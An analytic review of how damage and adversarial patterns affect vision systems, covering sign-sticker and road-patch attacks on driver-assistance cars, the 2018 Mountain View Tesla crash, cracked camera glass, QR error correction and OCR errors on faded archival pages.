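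The last safeguard is the driver. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, which means it steers and controls speed while a person watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. This safeguard works only if the driver notices the error in time, and a wrong speed limit on a dashboard is easier to notice and ignore than a sudden movement of the steering wheel.

### The 2017 argument over moving cameras

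In 2017, researchers were debating whether a car's movement protects it from misleading signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, thought it largely does. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered the pictures to fool either a detector or a classifier. They then printed the altered pictures on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances stood in for a few metres on the road. They ran the detector on all the photographs, including those of signs altered to fool the classifier.

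| Printed stop signs | Recognised by the detector at 0.5 m | Recognised by the detector at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 signs, unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| The same 100, altered in many small steps to fool the detector | 29% | 27% |
| 30 other signs, unaltered | 67% | 30% |
| The same 30, altered in one large step to fool the classifier | 47% | 7% |

The attack on the detector more than halved recognition at the shorter distance and made almost no difference at the longer one. Lu and colleagues' explanation was that the pattern was too fine for the camera to resolve from farther away. They concluded that an approaching car would read most frames correctly and so would usually make the right decision.

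The table supports a narrower conclusion. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72 per cent of the 100 unaltered signs, so there were few correct readings for the attack to disrupt. The pattern computed against the classifier did more harm at the longer distance, apparently because it was coarser. Lu and colleagues also used methods not designed to work from several distances, and they left open whether such a method was possible.

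In December 2017, three of the same four researchers published a paper that a survey by Wang and colleagues lists among those that hid a traffic sign from a detector in the physical world. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

Hairline cracks and light scratches should fade from view at a distance, as the fine printed patterns did. A bleached sign or a large patch of rust looks much the same from 50 metres as from 10, so driving towards it mainly makes the damage larger in the car's camera image.

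### Testing cars that people can buy

Success against one car is weak evidence of success against others. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't identify the cars, but they list five models from which the four were drawn: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, including one that recognised both.

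The researchers rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they computed the patterns against two publicly available detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars. This produced six altered versions of each sign and, across the cars, 30 combinations to test. They drove each car towards each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

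All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations fooled the car in all three runs and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average of 51.6 per cent when transferring attacks between models.

Those two averages don't measure quite the same thing. The earlier papers generally counted individual frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches, and a car can misread many frames and still display the sign. Three runs per combination is also very few, since a sticker that worked half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted all the sales of all five brands and tested only one model from each of four.

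Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a sign that fools a research model will fool a car. The same caution applies to AdvWT, because its success rates came from classifiers that the search could query hundreds of times. The study is less informative about ordinary wear, since it included only clean signs and signs with computed stickers. A car that is not fooled by a sticker designed for a different detector may still fail on a sign that has lost half its paint.

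### What happens when a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep signs in memory for much longer than ordinary tracking would allow. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. These cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed the spot, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

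Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because one successful detection during the approach is enough for the car to store it. It makes it easier to plant a false one for the same reason. Suppose the car gets $m$ separate opportunities to store a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $x$. Then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

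If a car has five opportunities to store a detection and an attack works half the time at each, the car misses a real sign in only 3.1 per cent of approaches but displays a false one in 96.9 per cent. The number of opportunities is roughly $d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the detector can normally see the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a detection. A faster car therefore has fewer chances to correct a miss.

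The full version of the formula lets the success rate vary with distance, which considerably changed the results for the older attacks. One such attack hid a stop sign from its target detector in an average of 56.8 per cent of frames. But it worked only 10 per cent of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with memory would almost certainly have stored the sign. Its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6 per cent.

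It is tempting to conclude that memory protected the cars on the rooftop, but the results don't fit that explanation very well.

| Car and sign | Stored a sign after it was hidden | Attacks that worked, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 |
| Car 2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 |
| Car 3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 |
| Car 4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 |

The car without this memory resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Four cars are too few to rule out memory as a reason for the resistance, and Wang and colleagues say only that it may be a major factor. Differences between the cars' own networks and the two public detectors probably mattered at least as much.

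In 2017, Lu and colleagues expected a car to do the right thing if it read most frames correctly. But a car with this kind of memory needs to read only one frame correctly to respond to a hidden sign, while even a large majority of correct frames may not stop it from responding to a false one.

For worn signs, memory should help most when the damage makes the car miss a sign from only some distances. If a car has an 80 per cent chance of missing a faded sign at each attempt, the chance of missing it on five independent attempts is about 33 per cent. But the attempts may not be independent, because the paint is equally faded every time. If four signs in five are unreadable from anywhere and the fifth is always readable, the car still misses 80 per cent of them. Real wear presumably falls between these cases.

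Two cars with identical networks could respond very differently after misreading the same worn sign, depending on whether later readings replace earlier ones. If they do, a car that takes a worn "50" for an "80" from far away can correct itself as the digits get larger. Otherwise, the car keeps the answer it formed from its smallest and least detailed view of the sign. Wang and colleagues discuss this factor but didn't test it.

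### A pattern made to look like road dirt

Lane markings present a different problem, because a car steers by them continuously. A typical lane-centring system finds the painted lines in each frame, fits curves to them, plans a path down the middle and turns the steering wheel to follow it. The steering mechanism limits how fast the wheel can turn, so one misread frame has little effect on the car's position. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, calculated that at 45 mph one such frame could move a car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next.

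Lane-detection errors cause trouble only if they keep steering the car in the same direction. Sato and colleagues designed a printed road patch to produce such errors, with a pattern that resembles dust or white stains on asphalt. An optimisation program adjusted the pattern to bend the lane that the network detected. Because veering changes the camera's view of the road, the program also simulated the car's movement and redrew the later frames to match. It could use only shades of grey and had to keep the pattern darker than the lane lines and leave those lines intact.

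The researchers attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. They took 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives in California, inserted patches 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and tried to steer the simulated car left and right in each clip. They counted an attack as successful if the car moved 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time.

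Between 97.5 and 100 per cent of the 80 attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern was, and the successful ones took about 0.9 seconds on average, or around 18 frames. Each steering error added to the ones before it, so the car moved sideways faster and faster. If each frame had contributed only its own 0.3 millimetres, the car would have moved about half a centimetre. The researchers also replayed the effect of an attack in a real car with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials.

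The pattern was found by searching for marks that mislead OpenPilot, so its success rate of 97.5 per cent does not measure how often real dirt does the same. Nothing makes ordinary stains push a car the same way for 18 frames in a row, and if they push left in one frame and right in the next, most of the effect should cancel out. The study does establish that dirt-like marks between the lines can affect the network's output even when the lines are perfectly clear. Real dirt could be worse than the patch in one respect, because mud can cover the lines as well.

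In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would take over from the car before the attack began to work, even with the most visible pattern. With the fainter patterns, the figure was under 15 per cent, about the same as for a clean road patch. Most people evidently expect a car to cope with a dirty road, so they are unlikely to be ready to take over when it doesn't.

### The Mountain View crash

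Faded lines are a more obvious source of errors in the same direction, since a line can be faint for a hundred metres. The usual example is the crash that killed the driver of a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. The car was travelling on Autopilot along US Highway 101 towards a left exit. A gore, a widening triangle of pavement not meant for traffic, separated the exit lane from the car's lane and led to a concrete barrier.

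About 5.9 seconds before the crash, Autopilot steered the car left into the gore. Two seconds later it no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began accelerating towards its set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the barrier's crash cushion at 70.8 mph. The driver neither braked nor steered, and a game was open on his phone.

The NTSB reported that the markings separating the gore from the exit lane were worn. The line along the right side of the gore, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded for the first half of its length. When investigators drove through four days later, the line on the far side of the gore was more prominent. Tesla's engineers thought that Autopilot had probably lost track of its lane briefly, picked up the stronger line on the far side, or both.

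That explanation is plausible, but the NTSB didn't adopt it as a finding. It wrote that "an exact reason is not known" and attributed the steering error to limitations in the vision system's software. The sun was also shining towards the camera, and investigators couldn't determine its effect with certainty, although they found that a person could readily see the lines. The official probable cause consists of Autopilot's steering "due to system limitations" and the driver's failure to respond, which the NTSB put down to likely distraction by the game and too much reliance on Autopilot. Worn paint appears neither there nor among the 23 findings. (One finding does say that missing stripes probably didn't contribute, but it refers to optional markings inside the gore, not to the faded edge line.)

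In 15 days of the car's records, investigators found two earlier mornings when Autopilot had steered left, apparently near the same gore, and the driver had corrected it within two seconds. This suggests that something about the place regularly caused difficulty. The paint was not the only possible cause, because the road layout was the same and the driver passed at about the same time each morning, with the sun in a similar position. The crash cushion had also been hit at least five times in the previous three years, so the junction may simply be confusing.

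The other safeguards failed for reasons unrelated to wear. The car had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but it located the lane using only its vision system. Its emergency braking was designed to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions. Tesla warned owners not to use the steering feature where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous", but the software would switch on wherever it could detect markings, so the driver had to judge whether they were clear enough.

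GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, an article in the engineering trade press, describes Tesla's firmware update 2018.10.4 as designed to recognise poor and faded lane markings better. According to the NTSB, Tesla tried to send the update to this car 13 times in the nine days before the crash, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. It is unknown whether the update would have helped, and nobody can now test it on the same worn lines because California has since repainted them.

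In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate warning for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines, or when it finds neither a valid lane nor a car ahead to follow. The warning is useful when the paint is so faded that the software can't find a lane, but less dependable when a brighter line nearby looks like a valid lane edge, as the one on the far side of the gore may have.

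## Cracked phone screens and cracked camera lenses

Cracked glass can cause problems for a vision system in three ways. The system may have to recognise a broken phone, for example when a shop's machine identifies a phone that someone wants to sell. A scanner may have to read something displayed behind a phone's cracked screen, such as the QR code on a train ticket. Or the cracked glass may be in front of the system's camera, where it affects every picture until someone replaces it.

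### How a crack changes the picture

A crack is a thin gap in glass, usually filled with air. Light bends as it passes from glass to air, and if it meets the gap at more than about 42 degrees from the perpendicular, it reflects back into the glass. The crack therefore diverts some light that would have reached the camera, which leaves a dark line. It can also reflect light from the sun or a lamp into the camera, which leaves a bright line. The same crack may look black from one angle and white from another, and badly splintered glass can hide whatever is behind it.

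A crack in the screen of a phone half a metre away is as far from the camera as the phone itself, so both are in focus. But the crack may be too thin to matter. If a 15-centimetre phone is 150 pixels tall in the picture, each pixel covers a millimetre, and a crack a tenth of a millimetre wide fills only a tenth of each pixel it crosses. It will show up only if it is much brighter or darker than the phone around it, as it may be when it glints.

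A crack a few millimetres from the lens is far out of focus for a camera looking down a road. Light from each point in the scene enters across the whole opening of the lens, and a thin crack blocks only part of it. With an opening 2 millimetres across, a crack 0.1 millimetres wide blocks at most about 6 per cent of the light from any point, so it can't hide anything. Its faint shadow covers about 24 degrees of the view if the crack is 5 millimetres from the lens, and just over 1 degree if it is on a windscreen 10 centimetres away. Sunlight scattering off the crack can do more harm than the shadow because it spreads haze over the picture and lowers the contrast. A coin-sized patch of shattered glass is worse still because it is much wider than the opening and can block or scramble all the light from part of the scene.

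A chip can also leave the two faces of the glass at a slight angle to each other, so that spot acts as a weak prism. In ordinary glass, an angle of one degree between the faces bends light by about half a degree. In a camera picture that is 1,200 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, this moves distant objects by about 10 pixels. On a phone whose display lies a millimetre below the surface, the same chip moves the displayed image by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. This is one reason people can still read a phone through glass that would ruin a camera's picture.

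### Broken glass in front of a car's camera

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists how each part of a vehicle camera can fail. A lens may break when the car jolts or when other cars' tyres throw up gravel. The camera then keeps sending pictures at the normal rate, with an extra line or a more complicated pattern across them, so it appears to be working and software can't detect the failure as easily as it could if the pictures stopped.

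They also altered driving pictures to imitate the failures, using 130 different settings, and ran six object detectors on them. Some failures proved dangerous and others almost negligible. They couldn't give each failure a credible risk rating because they lacked reference data. A car maker needs to know how often lenses break as well as how a broken lens affects a detector, and they had no data on how often lenses break.

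Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2024), in *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, studied broken glass in much more detail. Working indoors, they first broke sheets of tempered glass with a small hammer and photographed a vehicle through them at different focal lengths. Even minor scratches showed up in the pictures, and a sheet with several fractures could blur almost the whole image.

Outdoors, the researchers put a small camera on a dashboard behind a coin-sized crack in the windscreen and filmed a moving vehicle and a person walking. They ran the video through YOLOv8, a widely used detector. It missed the vehicle in most frames, and in almost every frame it detected something that wasn't there. It found the person only intermittently and occasionally labelled them a surfboard. But in one frame the crack gave the car a clearer edge and raised the detector's confidence from 0.75 to 0.92.

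This collected damage is the most direct evidence in the study, but it comes from one crack, one vehicle and one person, and the researchers describe the results without counting frames. A crack in another part of the windscreen might have had much less effect.

### Simulating the fracture

Prabhakar and colleagues looked for more photographs of broken glass online but couldn't find enough to train a defence, so they wrote a program to generate cracks. The program scatters 10,000 points at random over a flat sheet and joins them into a mesh of triangles. It then picks a random point of impact and a random direction, and applies a force of 500 units. Stress passes from each point to its neighbours according to

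$$\sigma_{\text{next}} = \sigma \cos\theta$$

where $\sigma$ is the stress at the current point and $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of the force and the direction of the neighbour. The crack follows the edge with the greatest stress and stops when the stress reaches 300 units. Applied step after step, this rule favours cracks that run fairly straight. A crack that turned 30 degrees at every step would drop below 300 units in four steps, while one that turned 10 degrees would last for 34. Finally, the program links the stressed points by the shortest set of connections that joins them all, which fills in the branches of the pattern.

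The next stage makes the pattern look like glass. The program treats each crack as a tiny mirror and sets its brightness from its angle to the light. It then blurs the cracks, as a camera focused on the distance would, and lays them over an existing picture. It can also keep the cracks sharp and blur the scene, but this matters little for a car's camera, which has to focus on the road. The whole process takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with about 20 hours for the closest existing simulator.

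The program simplifies the physics considerably. Its force and stress have no real units, and its rendering equations cover reflection but not refraction, so it can't reproduce the 10-pixel shift in the example above. It is also unlikely that a single rule for spreading stress would suit a windscreen, a lens and a phone equally well, because different types of glass crack differently. According to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, fully tempered safety glass always breaks with highly branched cracks that divide it into small pieces, while other strengthened glass does so only if the load supplies enough energy.

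Prabhakar and colleagues do not search for cracks that cause errors, although they call the resulting pictures "adversarial samples" and "black-box adversarial attacks". Their program chooses the point and direction of impact at random, without using a detector, and they describe the cracks as "not artificially crafted to exploit specific model vulnerabilities". In the terms used for worn signs, this is simulated damage, not searched damage. Their results for broken glass are therefore closer to an average over randomly generated cracks, whereas the success rates of AdvWT, which learned its damage from traffic signs alone, are close to a worst case.

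### How much the detectors lost

In the version of their study published in 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues laid 10,000 simulated crack patterns over images from three public datasets. For comparison, they used 65 photographs of broken glass from Freepik, a stock-image site, and expanded them to 10,000 by shifting, flipping and cropping. They scored only objects behind a crack.

The score is average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent. In the results below, a detection is correct if its box and the true box share an area at least half as large as the total area they cover.

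| Pictures and detector | Object | Clean | Photographed cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.5% | 54.3% | 26.0% |
| | Truck | 62.0% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| | Car | 80.4% | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.6% | 69.7% | 17.8% |
| | Truck | 12.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| | Car | 59.0% | 50.7% | 57.7% |

The results make the most sense for BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. Photographed cracks lowered the detector's score by 9 to 12 points for every kind of object. Simulated cracks lowered it about as much as photographed ones for trucks, but more than twice as much for cars and more than three times as much for pedestrians, so the simulation seems to exaggerate the harm here. On KITTI, another driving collection, simulated cracks harmed car detection less than photographed ones did, so no simple correction would make the simulated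 results realistic.

One KITTI figure is very hard to believe. With photographed cracks over the pictures, the score for pedestrians rose from 25.6 to 69.7 per cent. Prabhakar and colleagues compare this with the car that the detector recognised more confidently because a crack sharpened its edge. Sharper edges might explain a few detections, but hardly a score that almost triples. The scoring is a more likely cause. Different cracks cover different parts of a picture, so the set of pedestrians behind the glass may have changed, and if that set was small, the score could swing widely.

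The researchers tested a detector called Faster R-CNN on the third collection, MS-COCO, which contains everyday scenes. The score for food fell from 35.3 per cent to 28.1 per cent with photographed cracks and 30.7 per cent with simulated ones. The score for people was 0.035 per cent on clean pictures and 0.024 per cent behind broken glass. A working detector does far better than that at finding people, so the set-up or the scoring was probably wrong, and the drop is not evidence that cracks make people harder to detect.

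Each collection had its own detector, so the table can't show which detector is least affected by cracks. It also doesn't support the researchers' claim that cracks made without knowledge of a model are sure to transfer from one model to another. Testing that would require running several detectors on the same cracked pictures. It does seem safe to conclude that cracks of this kind often make detection worse for objects directly behind them. The loss over a whole journey would be smaller, because most objects are behind a crack only part of the time, if at all.

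### Checking the simulation against real glass

Prabhakar and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to test whether the simulated cracks were realistic. It measures how much one distribution of values differs from another, and is zero when the two are the same. The divergence between the simulated and photographed cracks was 0.36. For comparison, the divergence between KITTI's street scenes and photographs of cats was 2.434.

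Pictures of streets and cats differ so much that being much closer than they are shows little. The main text doesn't explain which property of the pictures the distributions describe. If it is the brightness of the pixels, two patterns could match closely even though one has a few long cracks and the other has hundreds of short ones. The researchers also concluded from this measure that broken glass causes no significant distribution shift, yet the detectors lost 10 points or more on many of the same kinds of picture. Small shifts could be enough to confuse the detectors, but more probably the measure misses what they respond to, given how differently the two sets of cracks affected the detection of pedestrians.

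A better check would use the cracked windscreen the researchers already had. They could film a scene through clean glass, add a simulated copy of that crack, and see whether the detector made the same mistakes as it did behind the real one.

### Reading a code through a cracked display

A QR code is much better protected against damage than a traffic sign because its designers assumed that parts of it would be unreadable. The code is a grid of dark and light squares called modules. The smallest standard size has 21 modules on each side, or 441 in all. Of these, 208 form 26 groups of eight called codewords, each representing a number from 0 to 255. Some codewords carry the message, and the rest are check values that the encoding program calculates from the message using Reed-Solomon coding.

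A simplified example shows how check values can repair an error. Suppose the message is 3, 7, 2. The sender adds two check values. The first is the ordinary sum, 12, and the second is the sum after multiplying each number by its position, (1 × 3) + (2 × 7) + (3 × 2) = 23. A crack then makes the scanner read the 7 as a 9. The scanner calculates an ordinary sum of 14, which is 2 too high, and a second sum of 27, which is 4 too high. Dividing 4 by 2 shows that the error is in position 2, so the scanner subtracts 2 from the second number to recover the 7. Each wrong codeword uses up two check values because the scanner needs to find both the size of the error and its position. Real QR codes use a different arithmetic, which also protects the check values themselves.

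The standard defines four levels of correction, L, M, Q and H. Higher levels tolerate more damage but leave less room for the message. The last two columns of the table give an example in which a crack blackens every module in one column or row of the smallest code.

| Level | Message codewords | Check codewords | Wrong codewords it can repair | Chance of reading: crack down the right edge | Chance of reading: crack across the middle |
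|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 19 | 7 | 2 (8%) | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| M | 16 | 10 | 4 (15%) | 100% | 2% |
| Q | 13 | 13 | 6 (23%) | 100% | 22% |
| H | 9 | 17 | 8 (31%) | 100% | 76% |

(Levels L and M could in theory repair one more codeword each, but the standard keeps some of their check values in reserve to catch misreadings.)

The direction of the crack matters because a typical codeword is two modules wide and four tall. A vertical crack down the right edge passes through only three codewords, while a horizontal crack across the middle passes through ten, crossing two modules in each. Since about half the modules were already dark, roughly a quarter of those ten codewords are unchanged, and on average 7.5 are wrong. Level H can usually repair that many, but the lower levels usually can't. The figures assume that dark and light modules are equally common and randomly arranged, and that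 the scanner has found the code.

A crack that blackens a whole row of a QR code is severe damage. On a code 3 centimetres wide, each module (one of the small squares that make up the code) is over a millimetre across, so a hairline crack covers less than a tenth of its width and the scanner will normally still read the module correctly. Damage to one of the three large corner squares can be more serious than its size suggests, because scanners use these squares to find the code and the check values don't protect them. A scanner may therefore fail to find a code whose message is intact.

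A QR scanner can also almost always detect when there are too many errors to repair, and it then returns no answer instead of a wrong one. The passenger can then tilt the phone or show the booking number. An ordinary image classifier, as described earlier, always picks a class, however bad the picture is.

Printed numerals and faces have no comparable protection against damage. If a crack or a scratch turns the "3" on a speed limit sign into an "8", nothing else on the sign shows that the digit was a "3", because the shape and colour are the same for "30" and "80". A face has plenty of redundancy, since a person can often recognise a friend from half of it, but that redundancy wasn't designed to guarantee recognition up to a known amount of damage.

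### The broken phone as an object

Research on damaged screens often aims to detect the damage. For example, *SSGD* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents the Smartphone Screen Glass Dataset, built to help factories inspect screens before they leave the production line. It has 2,504 pictures with 3,914 marked defects of seven types. Cracks make up 45 per cent of the defects, and the other types are broken areas, spots, scratches, light leakage, blots and broken membranes. Similar datasets exist for steel, rails, fabric, circuit boards and solar panels.

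Finding the defects turned out to be difficult, even with an industrial camera, a levelled platform and a black background. Han and colleagues trained a dozen detectors, and the best average precision was 22.3 per cent on pictures from one workstation and 27.8 per cent on those from the other. (This version of the score also demands more accurate boxes than the one in the table of driving results, so the two aren't comparable.)

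These figures don't measure whether a cracked phone confuses a program that recognises phones. A factory inspection system has to find cracks, whereas a phone recogniser should ignore them and still identify the phone. SSGD's pictures would not make a good test of this either, because they show panels of glass on an inspection platform, not phones on a table or in someone's hand, and the defects arose in production, not from use.

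Irshad and colleagues suggested that their findings on signs might apply to fractured phones, but they didn't test any. Neither did Prabhakar and colleagues or Han and colleagues. None of these studies reports an accuracy for recognising cracked phones, compares accuracy on the same phones before and after they broke, or measures how accuracy changes as the cracks spread.

Without such figures, we can only guess at the effect of a crack, which probably depends on the task. A vision model trained on billions of web pictures should usually still recognize a cracked phone as a phone, because its training data probably included many of them and a phone's outline survives most falls. Telling phone models apart is harder, because they may differ only in the width of a border or the position of a small camera, which a crack can easily cover.

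## Faded and stained documents

A printed page has no check values like those in a QR code, but readers can often work out a faded letter from the rest of the word, as in "invo ce". Numbers and names are much harder to recover this way. Nothing in "1, 00" shows which digit is missing, and the amount may be the only thing a bank or tax office needs from the document.

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns pictures of text into digital text. Irshad and colleagues didn't test documents. Other researchers have tested OCR on thousands of creased, tilted, badly lit and poorly scanned pages, but none of the main recent tests measures the effect of fading alone.

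### How an 8 becomes a 3

A computer can store the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Many older OCR programs begin by turning the page into pure black and white, using a threshold. Suppose the paper has a brightness of 230 and fresh ink 40, so a threshold of 135 separates them easily. Then the ink fades unevenly, until the right side of an "8" is at 110 and the left side at 150. The program turns the right side black and the left side white, which leaves a "3". (The numbers are invented for the example.)

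A person would still see the left side, because it is 80 levels darker than its surroundings. Raising the threshold to 190 would preserve it, but a coffee stain that darkens the paper to 170 would then turn solid black and hide the text on it. Using a separate threshold for each small area helps with both problems, but can still fail where the edge of a stain crosses a character.

Newer programs usually work from shades of grey or colour, so a pale stroke still counts as weak evidence. They differ in how much they rely on context. A classic recogniser finds each line of text, moves along it and scores the possible characters at each position. If the left side of the "8" is gone, "3" gets the highest score. A vision-language model connects an image network to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and generates the text piece by piece. The probability of each piece depends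 on both the picture and the text already generated.

Bayes' rule gives a simplified account of how the two kinds of evidence combine:

$$\frac{P(8 \mid \text{image, text})}{P(3 \mid \text{image, text})} = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid 8)}{P(\text{image} \mid 3)} \times \frac{P(8 \mid \text{text})}{P(3 \mid \text{text})}$$

Suppose the damaged mark is four times as likely to come from a "3" as from an "8", so the first ratio is 1/4. If the lines above list items costing 1,000 and 800, the text might favour "8" by 20 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 5 to 1 for "8", the correct digit. But if the page also gives last year's total as 1,300, the text may favour "3" and reinforce the mistake.

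Classic recognisers and vision-language models tend to make different errors when they misread words. A classic recogniser might turn "contract" into "c0ntract", which a reader or a spelling checker will notice. A vision-language model is more likely to produce "contact", which looks fine. A single misread digit is equally hard to notice from either program, because "1,300" looks plausible whichever one produced it.

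### One wrong character in two thousand

The usual measure of a text reader is the character error rate (CER). A scoring program finds the smallest number of single-character changes that separate the output from a correct transcription, and divides it by the length of the correct text:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted characters, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number added and $N$ the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

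If a system reads "1,800" as "1,300", the character error rate (CER) for that field is one in five, or 20 per cent. Over a page of 2,000 characters, the same error gives a CER of 0.05 per cent, as would a missing comma. An invented name of 13 characters adds 0.65 per cent, less than 14 misread full stops. The same page could contain 20 wrong digits and still have a CER of 1 per cent, which most people would call excellent.

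### Old pages and invented words

The best evidence on real damage comes from Uruguay's Berrutti archive, which holds over 3 million microfilmed pages, mainly from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 OCR programs on 175 of these pages, most of them typewritten. The scans are pure black and white, so any stroke too pale for the scanner's threshold was lost before a program tried to read it.

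| Program | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | Vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| docTR | Classic | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Vision-language model | 6.20% | 22.45% |
| Tesseract | Classic | 11.86% | 20.92% |

On a typical page, Qwen got about 34 characters in 2,000 wrong, against about 115 for docTR. But Qwen's mean CER was more than six times its median because it did very badly on a few pages. Some vision-language models skipped large parts of a page, and others got stuck repeating themselves, often after a long row of dots. Most vision-language models did better than classic programs on a typical page, but docTR's mean CER was lower than nine of the fourteen vision-language results. Gardella and colleagues' conclusion that vision-language models consistently do better therefore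 doesn't hold for mean CER. Someone digitising a whole archive might reasonably prefer a program that fails badly on fewer pages.

The researchers told the models not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible, except for some specialised models that accept only a fixed instruction. When a patch had no recoverable text, most of the models in their examples still produced plausible words. Different models produced different words for the same patch, which is good evidence that the words came from language patterns the models had learned and not from the page. In lists of names, some models added people who weren't there, which is among the worst errors OCR can make in an archive used for human rights investigations.

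Damage doesn't explain all of these errors. Some of the lists with added names were clear, and where models replaced one person or country with another, the original was usually legible too. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so it is hard to say how much more often they occur on damaged text. The pages also combine noise, overlapping marks and scanning defects, and the study doesn't separate out the effect of faded ink.

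Classic recognisers can still match or outperform vision-language models when trained on similar documents. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models with two classic programs, Kraken and Tesseract, on scans of old Greek and Arabic books. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had a median character error rate of 4.1 per cent in Greek, level with the best vision-language model, and 3.1 per cent in Arabic, compared with 10.5 per cent for the best vision-language model. Tesseract, which had not had that training, was the worst in Arabic at 24.6 per cent.

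A second experiment tested whether the programs would reproduce text as shown when its characters were rearranged. At the strongest setting, the median CER rose by 11 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for the classic programs. Even the classic programs may therefore have learned which letters usually follow which, although unfamiliar sequences could be harder to read for other reasons.

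A model can draw on the image even when it makes a fluent mistake. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each piece of output with and without the image. When the model olmOCR substituted a real Greek word for the right one, the image had contributed less than it did to ordinary misreadings. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image had contributed more to these substitutions than to ordinary misreadings. Similar-looking errors can therefore have different causes and may need different remedies.

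### When the model corrects legible text

Fading often changes one letter into a similar one. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind without damaging the page. They produced 1,455 clean pages in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5 per cent of the characters, for example by scrambling "standard" into "sdanartd" or using lookalike letters to make "stsndord". The correct transcription was the text as displayed.

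On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of classic programs by at most 0.72 points, but raised that of one vision-language model, InternVL3.5-4B, by as much as 6.9 points. Google's Gemini-3-Flash was an exception among the general models, with a rise of at most 0.23 points. Using a language model therefore does not inevitably lead to rewriting.

olmOCR made errors on 4.8 per cent of the scrambled words, and 59 per cent of those errors consisted of changing the word back to its original spelling. It therefore "corrected" only about 3 in 100 scrambled words. On a badly faded page, such a correction would often be right, because the document originally contained the normal spelling.

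More worryingly, errors also spread to unaltered words. When other words on the page were scrambled, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words rose from 0.40 to 2.93 per cent, while Tesseract's rose only from 0.40 to 0.57 per cent. Lee and colleagues didn't test stains or any other visual damage, but if stains have the same effect, checking only the stained part of a page will miss some of the mistakes they cause.

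### Photographs of creased and tilted pages

Larger tests use photographs of fresh printouts. For *WildDoc*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) printed pages from three existing collections, creased or bent some of them, and collected over 12,000 photographs taken under different lighting and from different angles. The damage is physical, but the researchers caused it, so it falls between collected and simulated damage.

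GPT-4o's score on one of the collections, DocVQA, fell from 91.5 on the original scans to 63.2 on the photographs. Across the whole test, it lost about 34 points on wrinkled, creased or bent pages and only 9 on pages photographed from a screen. On a sample of questions, people answered 97.2 per cent correctly from the photographs and 98.1 per cent from the originals. This comparison with people, which the study of worn signs lacks, makes the drop in the models' scores much easier to interpret.

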